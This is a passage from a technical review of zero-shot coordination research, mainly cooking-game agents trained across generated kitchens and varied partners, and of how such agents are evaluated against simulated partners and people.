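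Other evidence from tests with people is less detailed. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes UserRL, a 2025 framework in which agents practise travel planning, persuasion and other tasks with simulated users. The survey reports that human tests confirmed the gains, although UserRL's users were role-playing language models, the kind that did not improve the writing assistant in the study by Suh and colleagues.

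Phan and colleagues trained a simulated user, MIMESIS, on human conversations and on people's own accounts of why they sent each message. They then trained it with rewards for 13 difficult behaviours, including changing its requirements and refusing to clarify. The reward also depended on the user staying consistent with its task, which keeps a difficult user competent. For example, it could withhold a fact only if it had that fact.

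An assistant trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54 points across eight environments, compared with 26.10 for one trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and it did better with all nine unfamiliar simulated users. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, the assistant that people preferred also did better in tests with unfamiliar simulators, which is some reason to expect the gain to carry over to real people. But five of the nine simulated users were general-purpose models of the kind that made τ-bench about 20 points too easy, so the size of any gain with real people is unknown.

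## Varying the environment instead of the partner, or both

Most of the methods so far vary the partner while the task stays the same. Jha and colleagues tried the reverse in 2025. In their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), one agent trains in self-play, without a population, but gets a newly generated layout every episode. If S(a, b, m) is the average return of policies a and b in layout m, the learner's policy a maximises

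average over layouts m of S(a, a, m).

Fictitious Co-Play and similar methods instead keep m fixed and average S(a, b, m) over partners b. McKee and colleagues had already trained self-play agents on thousands of kitchens, but they did not test whether this helped the agents work with partners they had not trained with.

### Why a new layout can break a convention

In the two-door game, both doors give the same reward, so self-play settles on one of them by chance. Suppose the agents instead play in many different rooms, where a match at the nearer door gives a reward of 1 and a match at the farther door gives 0.8. Early in training, each agent's teammate still picks doors at random, so the nearer door gives an average reward of 0.5 and the farther one gives 0.4. Both agents gradually learn to choose the nearer door in every room. Agents from other training runs do the same, so they can all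 work together.

Varying the rooms helps only if they give the agents a reason to prefer one door. If the doors are equally near in every room, "always go left" works everywhere, so training in more rooms won't prepare an agent for a partner that goes right. Similarly, driving on the left works on every road in Britain, so practising on more British roads won't prepare a driver for France.

Jha and colleagues tested CEC on Dual Destination, the grid game in which two agents must enter different green squares. In training, they placed the agents and squares at random every episode and left out the original symmetrical layout. Each agent loses 1 point per step and gains 3 for every step the pair spends on different squares. A perfect pair loses 3 points in the three steps it takes to reach the squares, then earns 2 points a step for 97 steps, for a total of 191 out of 200, or 0.955. CEC agents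 from separate runs averaged 0.931 on the symmetrical layout and 0.966 on new random layouts. Fictitious Co-Play scored lower on the symmetrical layout, although it had trained there, and failed when the squares moved.

Random positions usually leave each agent closer to a different square, so the agents can split up by each going to the nearer one. They can't do this in the symmetrical layout, so the CEC agents had probably also learned to react to each other's first moves. A version without memory never reached a positive score, even in training.

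CEC scored lower when there were more equally good solutions. Adding a pair of pink squares that gave the same reward as the green pair reduced its score on the symmetrical layout to 0.404, still above Fictitious Co-Play's 0.251 and plain self-play's 0.083.

### Generating kitchens that two cooks can use

For Overcooked, the CEC generator builds each kitchen as follows:

1. Pick one of the five standard kitchens at random and keep only its walls and counters.
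2. Put an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a delivery point on counters that a cook can reach.
3. Add a second set of the same equipment on any free counters.
4. Put the cooks in random free cells, one on each side if a wall divides the kitchen.
5. Rotate half of the kitchens by 90 degrees.
6. Start again if the equipment is arranged as in one of the test kitchens.

These rules allow up to 1.16 × 10^17 kitchens. The second and fourth steps ensure that the cooks can make soup in all of them.

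In an earlier project, *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) trained agents on random kitchens without checking that soup could be made in them, and relied on the training methods to find the useful kitchens. They then tested the agents in the five standard kitchens, which none had trained in. The best agent, trained with a version of PAIRED, delivered more than one soup in only 14.6% of episodes, and most of the others almost never did. With Fictitious Co-Play partners, the best agent often did only slightly better than an agent acting at random.

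Unusable kitchens were probably only part of the problem. These agents trained for about 400 million steps, compared with 3 billion for CEC. Their test was also harder because their training kitchens had random walls. Every CEC training kitchen has the walls of one of the five test kitchens, so only the position of the equipment is new to CEC agents during testing.

### CEC in new kitchens and with people

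Jha and colleagues tested CEC in 100 more generated kitchens, along with Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents that had each trained in a single kitchen. The single-kitchen agents scored zero in all 100. CEC also had the highest average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens, where the other agents had trained and CEC had not.

Training CEC for another 100 million steps of self-play in one standard kitchen raised its cross-play score there but made it perform worse in the generated kitchens.

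The researchers then recruited 80 people, half for Counter Circuit and half for Coordination Ring. CEC scored higher with them than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, both of which had trained in these kitchens. Participants still rated CEC as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and they bumped into it less often than into any other agent.

Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC's adaptability may lower its score. If a person makes soup slowly, an agent that adapts to their method will deliver less soup than one that works independently. CEC also tended to move out of people's way, which makes it pleasant to work with but doesn't directly add to the score.

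### Generating partners across many kitchens

CEC agents still form conventions. Zhang and colleagues trained several of them on generated kitchens and compared their behavior in Coordination Ring. When carrying an onion in the bottom left corner, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Walking clockwise works in many layouts, so changing the layout doesn't remove the preference.

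Their method, Cross Environment Co-Play (CECP), uses these differences to supply partners:

1. Train eight agents separately by self-play, all on generated kitchens.
2. Save each one early, midway and late in training, and keep two of the eight back for testing.
3. Freeze the saved copies of the other six.
4. Train the learner with a random saved partner in a random kitchen each episode.

The learner also has to predict what the kitchen will look like after its next action. Its full objective is

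average over m and b of S(a, b, m) − λ · L,

where L is the average of −log p(s_{t+1} | z_t, a_t). Here z_t is the network's summary of everything the learner has seen so far, a_t is its own action, and p is the probability it gave to the state that came next. L is small when the predictions are good, and λ sets how much they count.

The next state depends on both cooks. If the partner is holding an onion at a pot, z_t must contain something about how this partner behaves for the learner to predict whether the onion will go in. The prediction task therefore encourages the network to represent its partner's behavior.

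Zhang and colleagues first tested CECP on a foraging game, much like the two-door game on a grid, in which two agents must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Every method did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved. CEC handled new positions but did worse with new partners, and when both were new, it scored about half as much as CECP. A learned rule such as "take the upper goal" would explain CEC's results, since it works wherever the goals are but fails with a partner that prefers the lower one.

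In Overcooked, CECP had the highest average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens, without having trained in them. It also beat CEC in 100 other generated kitchens, where the single-kitchen methods failed again. In a human study, 73 people each played one game with each of six agents, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. They scored significantly higher with CECP than with any other agent, including CEC, CoMeDi and Fictitious Co-Play. They also rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. The study did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC with people in the earlier study.

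Within any one kitchen, CECP's partners were about as varied as Fictitious Co-Play's and much less varied than CoMeDi's. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged 0.299 over the five standard kitchens, compared with 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.429 for CoMeDi. CECP's learner therefore seems to be better because it practises with moderately varied partners in many kitchens, helped by the prediction task. CECP also takes far more computation than CEC, because it needs seven training runs of 3 billion steps each, six for the partners and one for the learner, where CEC needs one.

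### Why the first attempt to combine them failed

Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine the two kinds of variety by adding E3T's noisy partner, with half of its actions random, to CEC. The average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens dropped from 130.5 to 28.2. Over the same number of training steps, the agent earned about half as much reward as plain CEC. The researchers think the partner's noise, on top of constantly changing kitchens, made learning too slow, and that a larger network and longer training might have helped.

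Random actions may also have been the wrong kind of variety. The learner can't use them to predict what its partner will do next, so it gains little from watching. They disrupt play most where the cooks depend on each other, which is why Yan and colleagues switched the noise off in Forced Coordination. A fifth of the CEC generator's wall plans come from that kitchen, but the combined method used the same noise everywhere. A CECP partner instead follows one policy for the whole episode, which the learner can discover.

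When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, cross-play scores were clearly lower throughout training. They did not try adding the task to CEC, however, so it may account for some of CECP's lead over CEC, and the varied partners may contribute less than the comparison suggests.

The learner's internal summary provides some evidence that the partners matter too. A simple classifier could predict from z_t whether the partner was an early, middle or late copy, and became more accurate as the episode went on. The same test on CEC's network found nothing comparable. We should expect this, because a CEC agent only trains with a partner exactly as skilled as itself.

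The CECP learner also acts on this information. In one Coordination Ring situation, it is carrying an onion while the nearer pot holds one onion and the upper pot holds two. With a well-trained partner, it usually uses the nearer pot, since the partner will probably bring the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the upper pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. But the researchers found that z_t mostly captures the partner's general level of skill and little about its particular plans.

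### Blocking part of a familiar environment

A designer can't always rearrange the environment. A warehouse simulator, for example, may come with one fixed floor plan. The method in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, which gives each partner a situation to avoid, needs only one layout. If r is the ordinary reward for a step, the partner's reward is

r − α if the step leads to a blocked situation, and r otherwise.

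In the two-door game, blocking either door produces a partner that uses the other, and both partners can succeed with a suitable teammate. The learner plays the ordinary game, half the time with a copy of itself and half with partners that avoid a blocked situation. In practice, the penalty for reaching a blocked situation also applies near it and grows as the agents approach. In Counter Circuit, this raised the cross-play score by 45 points over a penalty that applied only to the exact situation.

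*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* calls the blocked games virtual environments. Blocking changes a partner's objective more than its surroundings, so the method is closer to drawing random rewards, as in hidden-utility self-play, than to generating kitchen layouts.

State blocking works very well where there are many equally good conventions. In one test game, four agents start in the middle of a grid and must cover four goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. The maximum score is about 990. Every method scored above 940 in self-play, but in cross-play state blocking scored 957, Fictitious Co-Play 236 and E3T 131.

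The researchers also compared cross-play scores in Overcooked:

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| CEC | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| E3T | 38 | 98 | 165 | 105 |

Here CEC beats Fictitious Co-Play in only one of the four kitchens, a much less favourable result than the average in its own paper. CEC had the advantage of training for 3 billion steps, against 30 million for the others, but the others trained in the kitchen where they were tested, which CEC's standard generator excludes. These results favour varied partners for an agent that will always work in one known kitchen. We can't infer from them how state blocking would do in a new kitchen, because each of its learners was tested in the kitchen where it had trained.

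### Choosing the level and the co-player together

CECP draws kitchens and partners independently. A curriculum could instead look for the combinations that the learner finds hardest. *MAESTRO* illustrates why it should choose both at once with a small table of invented regrets, for three opponents on four levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent A** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
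| **Opponent B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| **Opponent C** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| **Average** | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Level 3 and opponent C have the highest averages, but together they give a regret of only 0.4. The highest regret is 0.6, for opponent A on level 1.

MAESTRO saves frozen copies of the learner during training and uses them as opponents. For each opponent, it keeps a separate store of the levels where the learner's estimated regret was highest. The learner practises most against the opponent whose store contains the level with the highest estimated regret, while MAESTRO keeps trying new random levels to refill the stores.

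In a laser-tag game and a car race, agents trained with MAESTRO outperformed agents trained with six combinations of methods that chose levels and opponents separately. The tests used hand-designed levels that were new to the MAESTRO agents, which also beat specialists trained only on the test level. As the opponents improved during training, MAESTRO shifted towards smaller mazes, where the players meet sooner.

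These are two-player zero-sum games, in which earlier versions of an agent make reasonably varied opponents. The paper's guarantees cover only such games, and it leaves cooperation to future work. Ruhdorfer and colleagues left MAESTRO out of their cooking benchmark for this reason.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to Overcooked. The study generated 6,000 small kitchens, used a path-finding program to check that the cooks could reach everything, and replaced regret with a simpler rule of practising most on the combinations with the lowest return. In five new kitchens, its learner did better with a human proxy than MAESTRO did. With 20 real people, it scored highest in all but the hardest kitchen. In cross-play, MAESTRO did worse than choosing kitchens at random.

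You and colleagues conclude that regret is unsuitable for games with a shared reward, but their experiment doesn't establish this. As with ROTATE, lowering the regret for a given kitchen and partner is the same as raising the return. The problem is probably their estimate of regret, which measured how far the learner's rewards exceeded its own predictions. A learner that always fails with some partner comes to predict no reward and gets none, so the estimate is close to zero even if a better cook could have succeeded. This would also explain why easy kitchens filled a growing share of MAESTRO's stores during training.

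Choosing by low return has the opposite fault, since it favours combinations in which no agent could do well, as You et al. acknowledge. They also acknowledge that their partners, eight past copies of the learner, offer little variety. ROTATE estimates regret by training a best response to each partner. This might work better in a joint curriculum, but repeating it across thousands of kitchens would take a lot of computation.

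### When changing the environment is enough

An agent that will work in unfamiliar environments has to train in many environments. Agents trained in a single kitchen scored no points in a new one, however varied their training partners were.

Whether varied environments can also replace varied partners depends on what the learner needs to know about its partner. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes a task as having collaborative pressure when the learner's best policy depends on hidden characteristics of its partner. This pressure is weak when the layout usually shows who should do what, and agents from separate runs can then arrive at the same behaviour. Dual Destination is mostly like this, and CEC came close to a perfect score there without training with any partner other than itself.

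Self-play in new kitchens can't teach an agent about traits its copy never has. The copy is never much slower than the learner, and if both are trained only to score highly, neither will stick to tomatoes regardless of score. For a household robot, these differences between people matter as much as differences between homes, so its training would need to vary both.

Varying the layout also fails to remove conventions that work in every layout. Hanabi is the clearest example. Jha and colleagues suggest that their approach may be promising for it, but they define a layout as a way of setting the game's starting state, and Hanabi already varies that state by shuffling the deck before every game. Self-play agents therefore train on an enormous number of starting states. In tests by Hu and colleagues, they still did very badly with agents from other training runs, because a code such as "a colour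 hint means discard" works equally well whatever cards the players hold.

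## How to tell whether generated partners are any good

Researchers judge a generator by measuring how much its partners differ, or by training a learner with them and testing it with teammates it has never met. The first method can mislead because partners can look varied without teaching the learner anything, and the second because the test may happen to suit the learner.

### Three partners and six measures

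Suppose a wall separates the partner from the learner. For nine steps, the partner takes tomatoes from a left or a right crate. In the tenth, it pushes them through an upper or a lower hatch. The learner can't see over the wall and has to choose a hatch to wait at. The team scores 10 if the learner chooses the correct hatch and 0 otherwise.

Partner A uses the left crate and the upper hatch, B the right crate and the upper hatch, and C the left crate and the lower hatch. A and B act differently in nine steps out of ten, but the learner should wait at the upper hatch with either partner. C acts almost exactly like A, but the learner has to wait at the lower hatch with C.

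| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Expected action variation | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of whole trajectories | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Words that differ in a one-line description | 1 | 1 |
| Diversity of the partners' event counts | 6,723 | 163 |
| Diversity of their best responses' event counts | 0 | 1 |
| Points each partner loses if the two swap best responses | 0 | 10 |

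Only the last two measures rank the useful difference higher. Expected action variation depends mostly on the crates, because the partner spends most of its time there. Comparing whole trajectories gives both pairs the same score, because a single different step makes two sequences different. Text embeddings could favour either pair, because the descriptions differ by "left" and "right" in one pair and by "upper" and "lower" in the other.

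The event-count measure comes from *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a public toolkit for testing learners. It lists how often each event happens in each agent's games, puts the dot products of these lists in a matrix, and takes the determinant. A's counts for the left crate, right crate, upper hatch and lower hatch are (9, 0, 1, 0). The determinant is 82² − 1² = 6,723 for A and B, and 82² − 81² = 163 for A and C. The best responses to A and B both wait once at the upper hatch, so their lists are identical and their determinant is 0.

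This measure depends on which events are listed. If the list included only "receives tomatoes", the best responses to A and C would also look identical. ZSC-Eval's list for Overcooked includes filling pots, using counters and moving, but not the direction of movement, so it could miss the difference between clockwise and anticlockwise cooks.

Swapping best responses needs no such list, but a partner can pass this test just by sabotaging anyone who doesn't give its handshake.

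### How ZSC-Eval chooses its test partners

ZSC-Eval generates test partners in much the same way as hidden-utility self-play generates training partners:

1. Draw random weights for game events, with at most three that aren't zero, and add the ordinary game score to discourage sabotage.
2. Train a partner to maximise each of these rewards, together with a best response. Discard any pair that can't deliver a dish.
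3. Sample many subsets of the partners and keep the one whose best responses have the most diverse event counts.
4. Add earlier checkpoints that score about half as much, so that the partners also vary in skill.

The researchers generated up to 194 candidates and tested each learner with 20 or 30 partners, depending on the kitchen. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* uses 12 partners, chosen from 24 or 60 candidates. The learner plays both roles with each partner because the two cooks may see different parts of the kitchen.

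### Dividing by the best possible return

A score of 40 is excellent with a partner that can earn at most 50 and poor with one that can earn 300. Best-response proximity adjusts for this by dividing the learner's return by the best return possible with that partner:

proximity(a, b) = V(a, b) / V(BR(b), b),

where a is the learner, b is the partner and BR(b) is its best response. The adjustment can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

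| Test partner | Best possible return | Learner X: return (proximity) | Learner Y: return (proximity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast cook | 300 | 270 (0.90) | 180 (0.60) |
| Slow cook | 100 | 40 (0.40) | 80 (0.80) |
| Cook that only serves | 50 | 10 (0.20) | 40 (0.80) |
| Average | 150 | 107 (0.50) | 100 (0.73) |

Learner X has the higher average return because it does very well with the fast cook, but Learner Y has the higher proximity because it gets most of the possible return with each partner.

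In practice, dividing returns by the best achievable return may hardly change the ranking. In a simulated football game, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same order by goals as by proximity. The learner trained with Trajectory Diversity came first. It averaged only 0.40 goals per attempt, but its proximity was 0.81 because even the best responses scored only about half the time. Wang and colleagues also divided by estimated best returns when they tested ROTATE, which led in the same five of six tasks with or without the adjustment.

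Measured by proximity, learners in ZSC-Eval's Overcooked tests achieved a smaller share of the possible return with highly skilled partners than with moderately skilled ones. Larger training populations also helped less with the highly skilled partners. Raw scores can hide this weakness because a highly skilled partner may earn many points even with a mediocre teammate.

The best return is an estimate from a training run. If that run doesn't reach the true best return, every learner's proximity will be too high. ROTATE therefore raises the estimate whenever any tested agent beats it.

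A bigger concern is that ZSC-Eval averages only the middle half of the results, to keep unusual ones from distorting the score. Suppose one learner reaches a proximity of 0.8 with 16 partners and 0 with the other four, while another reaches 0.7 with all 20. The first learner scores higher, 0.8 to 0.7, even though it fails completely with a fifth of its partners. Those failures may matter most for an agent that will work with strangers.

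### Test partners that resemble one method's training partners

Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hidden-utility self-play builds its training population much as ZSC-Eval builds its test partners. Hidden-utility self-play ranked first in 48% of their Overcooked comparisons, more than any other method. The similarity may explain some of this success, though the method also did well with real people in one of two kitchens. E3T usually ranked fifth or sixth, but the researchers had removed the network that predicts the partner's next action, so the result is weak evidence about the complete method.

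In the ROTATE tests, Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with test partners from self-play, which Wang and colleagues attribute to those partners being similar to the ones it trained with. CoMeDi nearly tied with ROTATE in two kitchens, also because it scored high with the self-play partners. But familiar partners don't guarantee success. BRDiv was one of the weaker methods overall, even though the test included its own kind of partner.

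Some researchers use the competing learners themselves as test partners. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) pools five trained agents with one imitator of human play and tests each of the six with the other five. This avoids testing an agent with its own copy, but every agent faces a different set of partners. The agent that is hardest to work with gets an easier test than the others, because it is never paired with itself.

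### When separate training runs share a habit

Cross-play between runs of the same method needs no outside partners. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) defend it as a low-effort first check, because agents from different runs that can't work together are unlikely to work with people.

Passing this check proves much less. If the agents from every run learn to make onion soup, they will cooperate perfectly with one another but fail with someone who fetches tomatoes. In Cramped Room, ten self-play agents scored 259 with their training teammates and 257 with one another. Yet another self-play agent failed almost completely in the same kitchen when paired with the anticlockwise cook that Lauffer and colleagues found.

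Gessler and colleagues also played with several older agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. When a person left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports cross-play between runs of the same method separately from cross-play with agents trained by other methods. It is harder for agents to pass the second test just by sharing a habit, unless every method produces agents with that habit, which might happen with a habit like making onion soup.

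### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations?

A learner can also fail with a stranger even when their conventions don't clash. Gessler and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of the cat-and-dog game. One player sees the animal and presses any of several buttons. Each button controls an odd-numbered bulb and an even-numbered bulb, and the animal determines which of the two the machine lights. The other player only has to check whether the lit bulb's number is odd or even.

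Self-play agents failed with players from other runs because their training teammates had always pressed the same button, so they had never seen the other bulbs. An agent trained with a teammate that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone.

The researchers then looked for the same problem in Overcooked. They collected situations from games between ten agents and continued training each agent with its own copy from those situations. They repeated this ten times during training. The table gives each agent's average score with its own copy, followed by its score with agents from other runs.

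| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Self-play from collected situations |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations, and that the game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The result in Forced Coordination supports these conclusions well, but in Coordination Ring, 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained. The collected situations also came from games with the same agents used in the test. Sharing them may have also raised cross-play scores by leading the ten agents towards similar conventions.

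Still, the experiment changes how to read many results in this field, because a varied population exposes the learner to new situations as well as new conventions, and an ordinary Overcooked score can't separate the two benefits. A new generator should therefore have to beat both ordinary self-play and self-play from varied starting situations.

*OvercookedV2* revises the game to make coordination harder to avoid. Each cook sees only nearby cells, the recipe changes, and sometimes only one cook can see it. Training from varied situations was not enough in this version, and every method tested did poorly in kitchens where the cooks had to establish a code during play.

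### A 2026 benchmark for adapting during play

Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) cite this criticism and build on the revised game in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. They tested in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model reads the record of its recent games and adapts without changing its weights.

The training data came from agents learning to play with 80 partners, generated by methods including Fictitious Co-Play and BRDiv. One model, Algorithm Distillation, learned to continue the record of an agent improving from beginner to expert. Another, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learned to predict an expert's action from a record of play. A third, adapted from AMAGO, trained on the same data to maximise the return.

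The test partners were four families of hand-written programs. The least helpful family contributed little without a capable teammate, and the most helpful did nearly everything alone. Each partner played 100 episodes with the model, which gave it plenty of time to adapt. These are the average returns:

| Test | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | AMAGO version | Random agent |
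|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The models scored about the same as a random agent in familiar kitchens and worse than one in new kitchens. Their scores hardly rose between the first 20 episodes and the last 20. Giving them a longer record, a larger network or access to the partner's actions made little difference.

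Some of the tests by Jing and colleagues could hardly distinguish a good learner from a bad one. In one familiar kitchen, both main models and the random agent scored 40 with the most helpful family and 0 with the two least helpful. The result seems to have depended only on the partner. The paper reports raw returns, so a score of 0 could mean that the learner failed or that no learner could have succeeded with that partner. Best-response proximity would help distinguish these cases.

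The failures in another kitchen are harder to excuse because the two main models averaged −7.9 and −15.9, while the random agent scored 0. Delivering the wrong dish there loses 20 points. The models also improved little while playing with new partners trained by reinforcement learning, even though these were more like the partners in their training data.

The benchmark doesn't fully separate unfamiliar partners from unfamiliar situations either. Its second test changes the kitchen and the partner together, so a low score could be due to either change. To check that the test partners were new, Jing and colleagues measured how often those partners acted differently from the training partners in the same situation, which was usually more than half the time. They conclude that success requires working out what the partner is doing, but this doesn't follow. In the tomato example, A and B differ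 in 90% of their actions and need the same response.

### Do simulated rankings hold up with people?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared simulated and human rankings. They had 145 people play one-minute games with seven agents in each of two kitchens. The table ranks five methods from 1 (best) to 5, including COLE, which trains a learner by repeatedly adding agents to a population. The last column shows the rank correlation with the human results, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

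| Kitchen and test partners | Hidden-utility | Maximum Entropy | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE | Self-play | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring: people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Imitator of human play | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit: people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
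| ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Imitator of human play | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

ZSC-Eval's partners matched the human ranking at least as well as the alternatives in both kitchens. Self-play agents matched it poorly in Counter Circuit, where COLE came first in their ranking and fourth in the human one. The imitator matched it well in one kitchen and less well in the other. It had learned from only about 16 recorded games per kitchen, according to Jing and colleagues, so it has little to copy when a new learner creates a situation that isn't in the recordings.

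Five methods are too few for these correlations to mean much. Every test ranked self-play last, which is easy to get right. If the other four were ranked at random, the correlation would still be 0.90 or higher one time in six.

The human rankings also differed between kitchens, with a correlation of only 0.60. This is the same as the correlation between the imitator's ranking and the human ranking in Counter Circuit. A ranking from one kitchen is therefore a weak guide to another kitchen, and an even weaker one to tasks outside a cooking game. The participants were also a narrow group. They were recruited through a university and aged 18 to 35, and nearly half had played the commercial version of *Overcooked*.

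Studies can also analyze fewer people than they recruit. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), another paper on the TALENTS method, collected data from 119 paid participants and excluded those who were inactive or failed attention checks. Judging from the published statistics, the analysis of scores included about 86 people and the analysis of teamwork ratings about 64, spread over three kitchens.

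In other studies, results from simulation have not always carried over to play with people. In tests by Jha and colleagues, Cross-Environment Cooperation scored higher than E3T in cross-play but not with people, although people rated Cross-Environment Cooperation more highly. Predicting the scores with people, even perfectly, would not have shown which partner they preferred.

Simmons and colleagues observe that researchers rarely test how well cross-play rankings predict results with people, which is one reason for their planned study.
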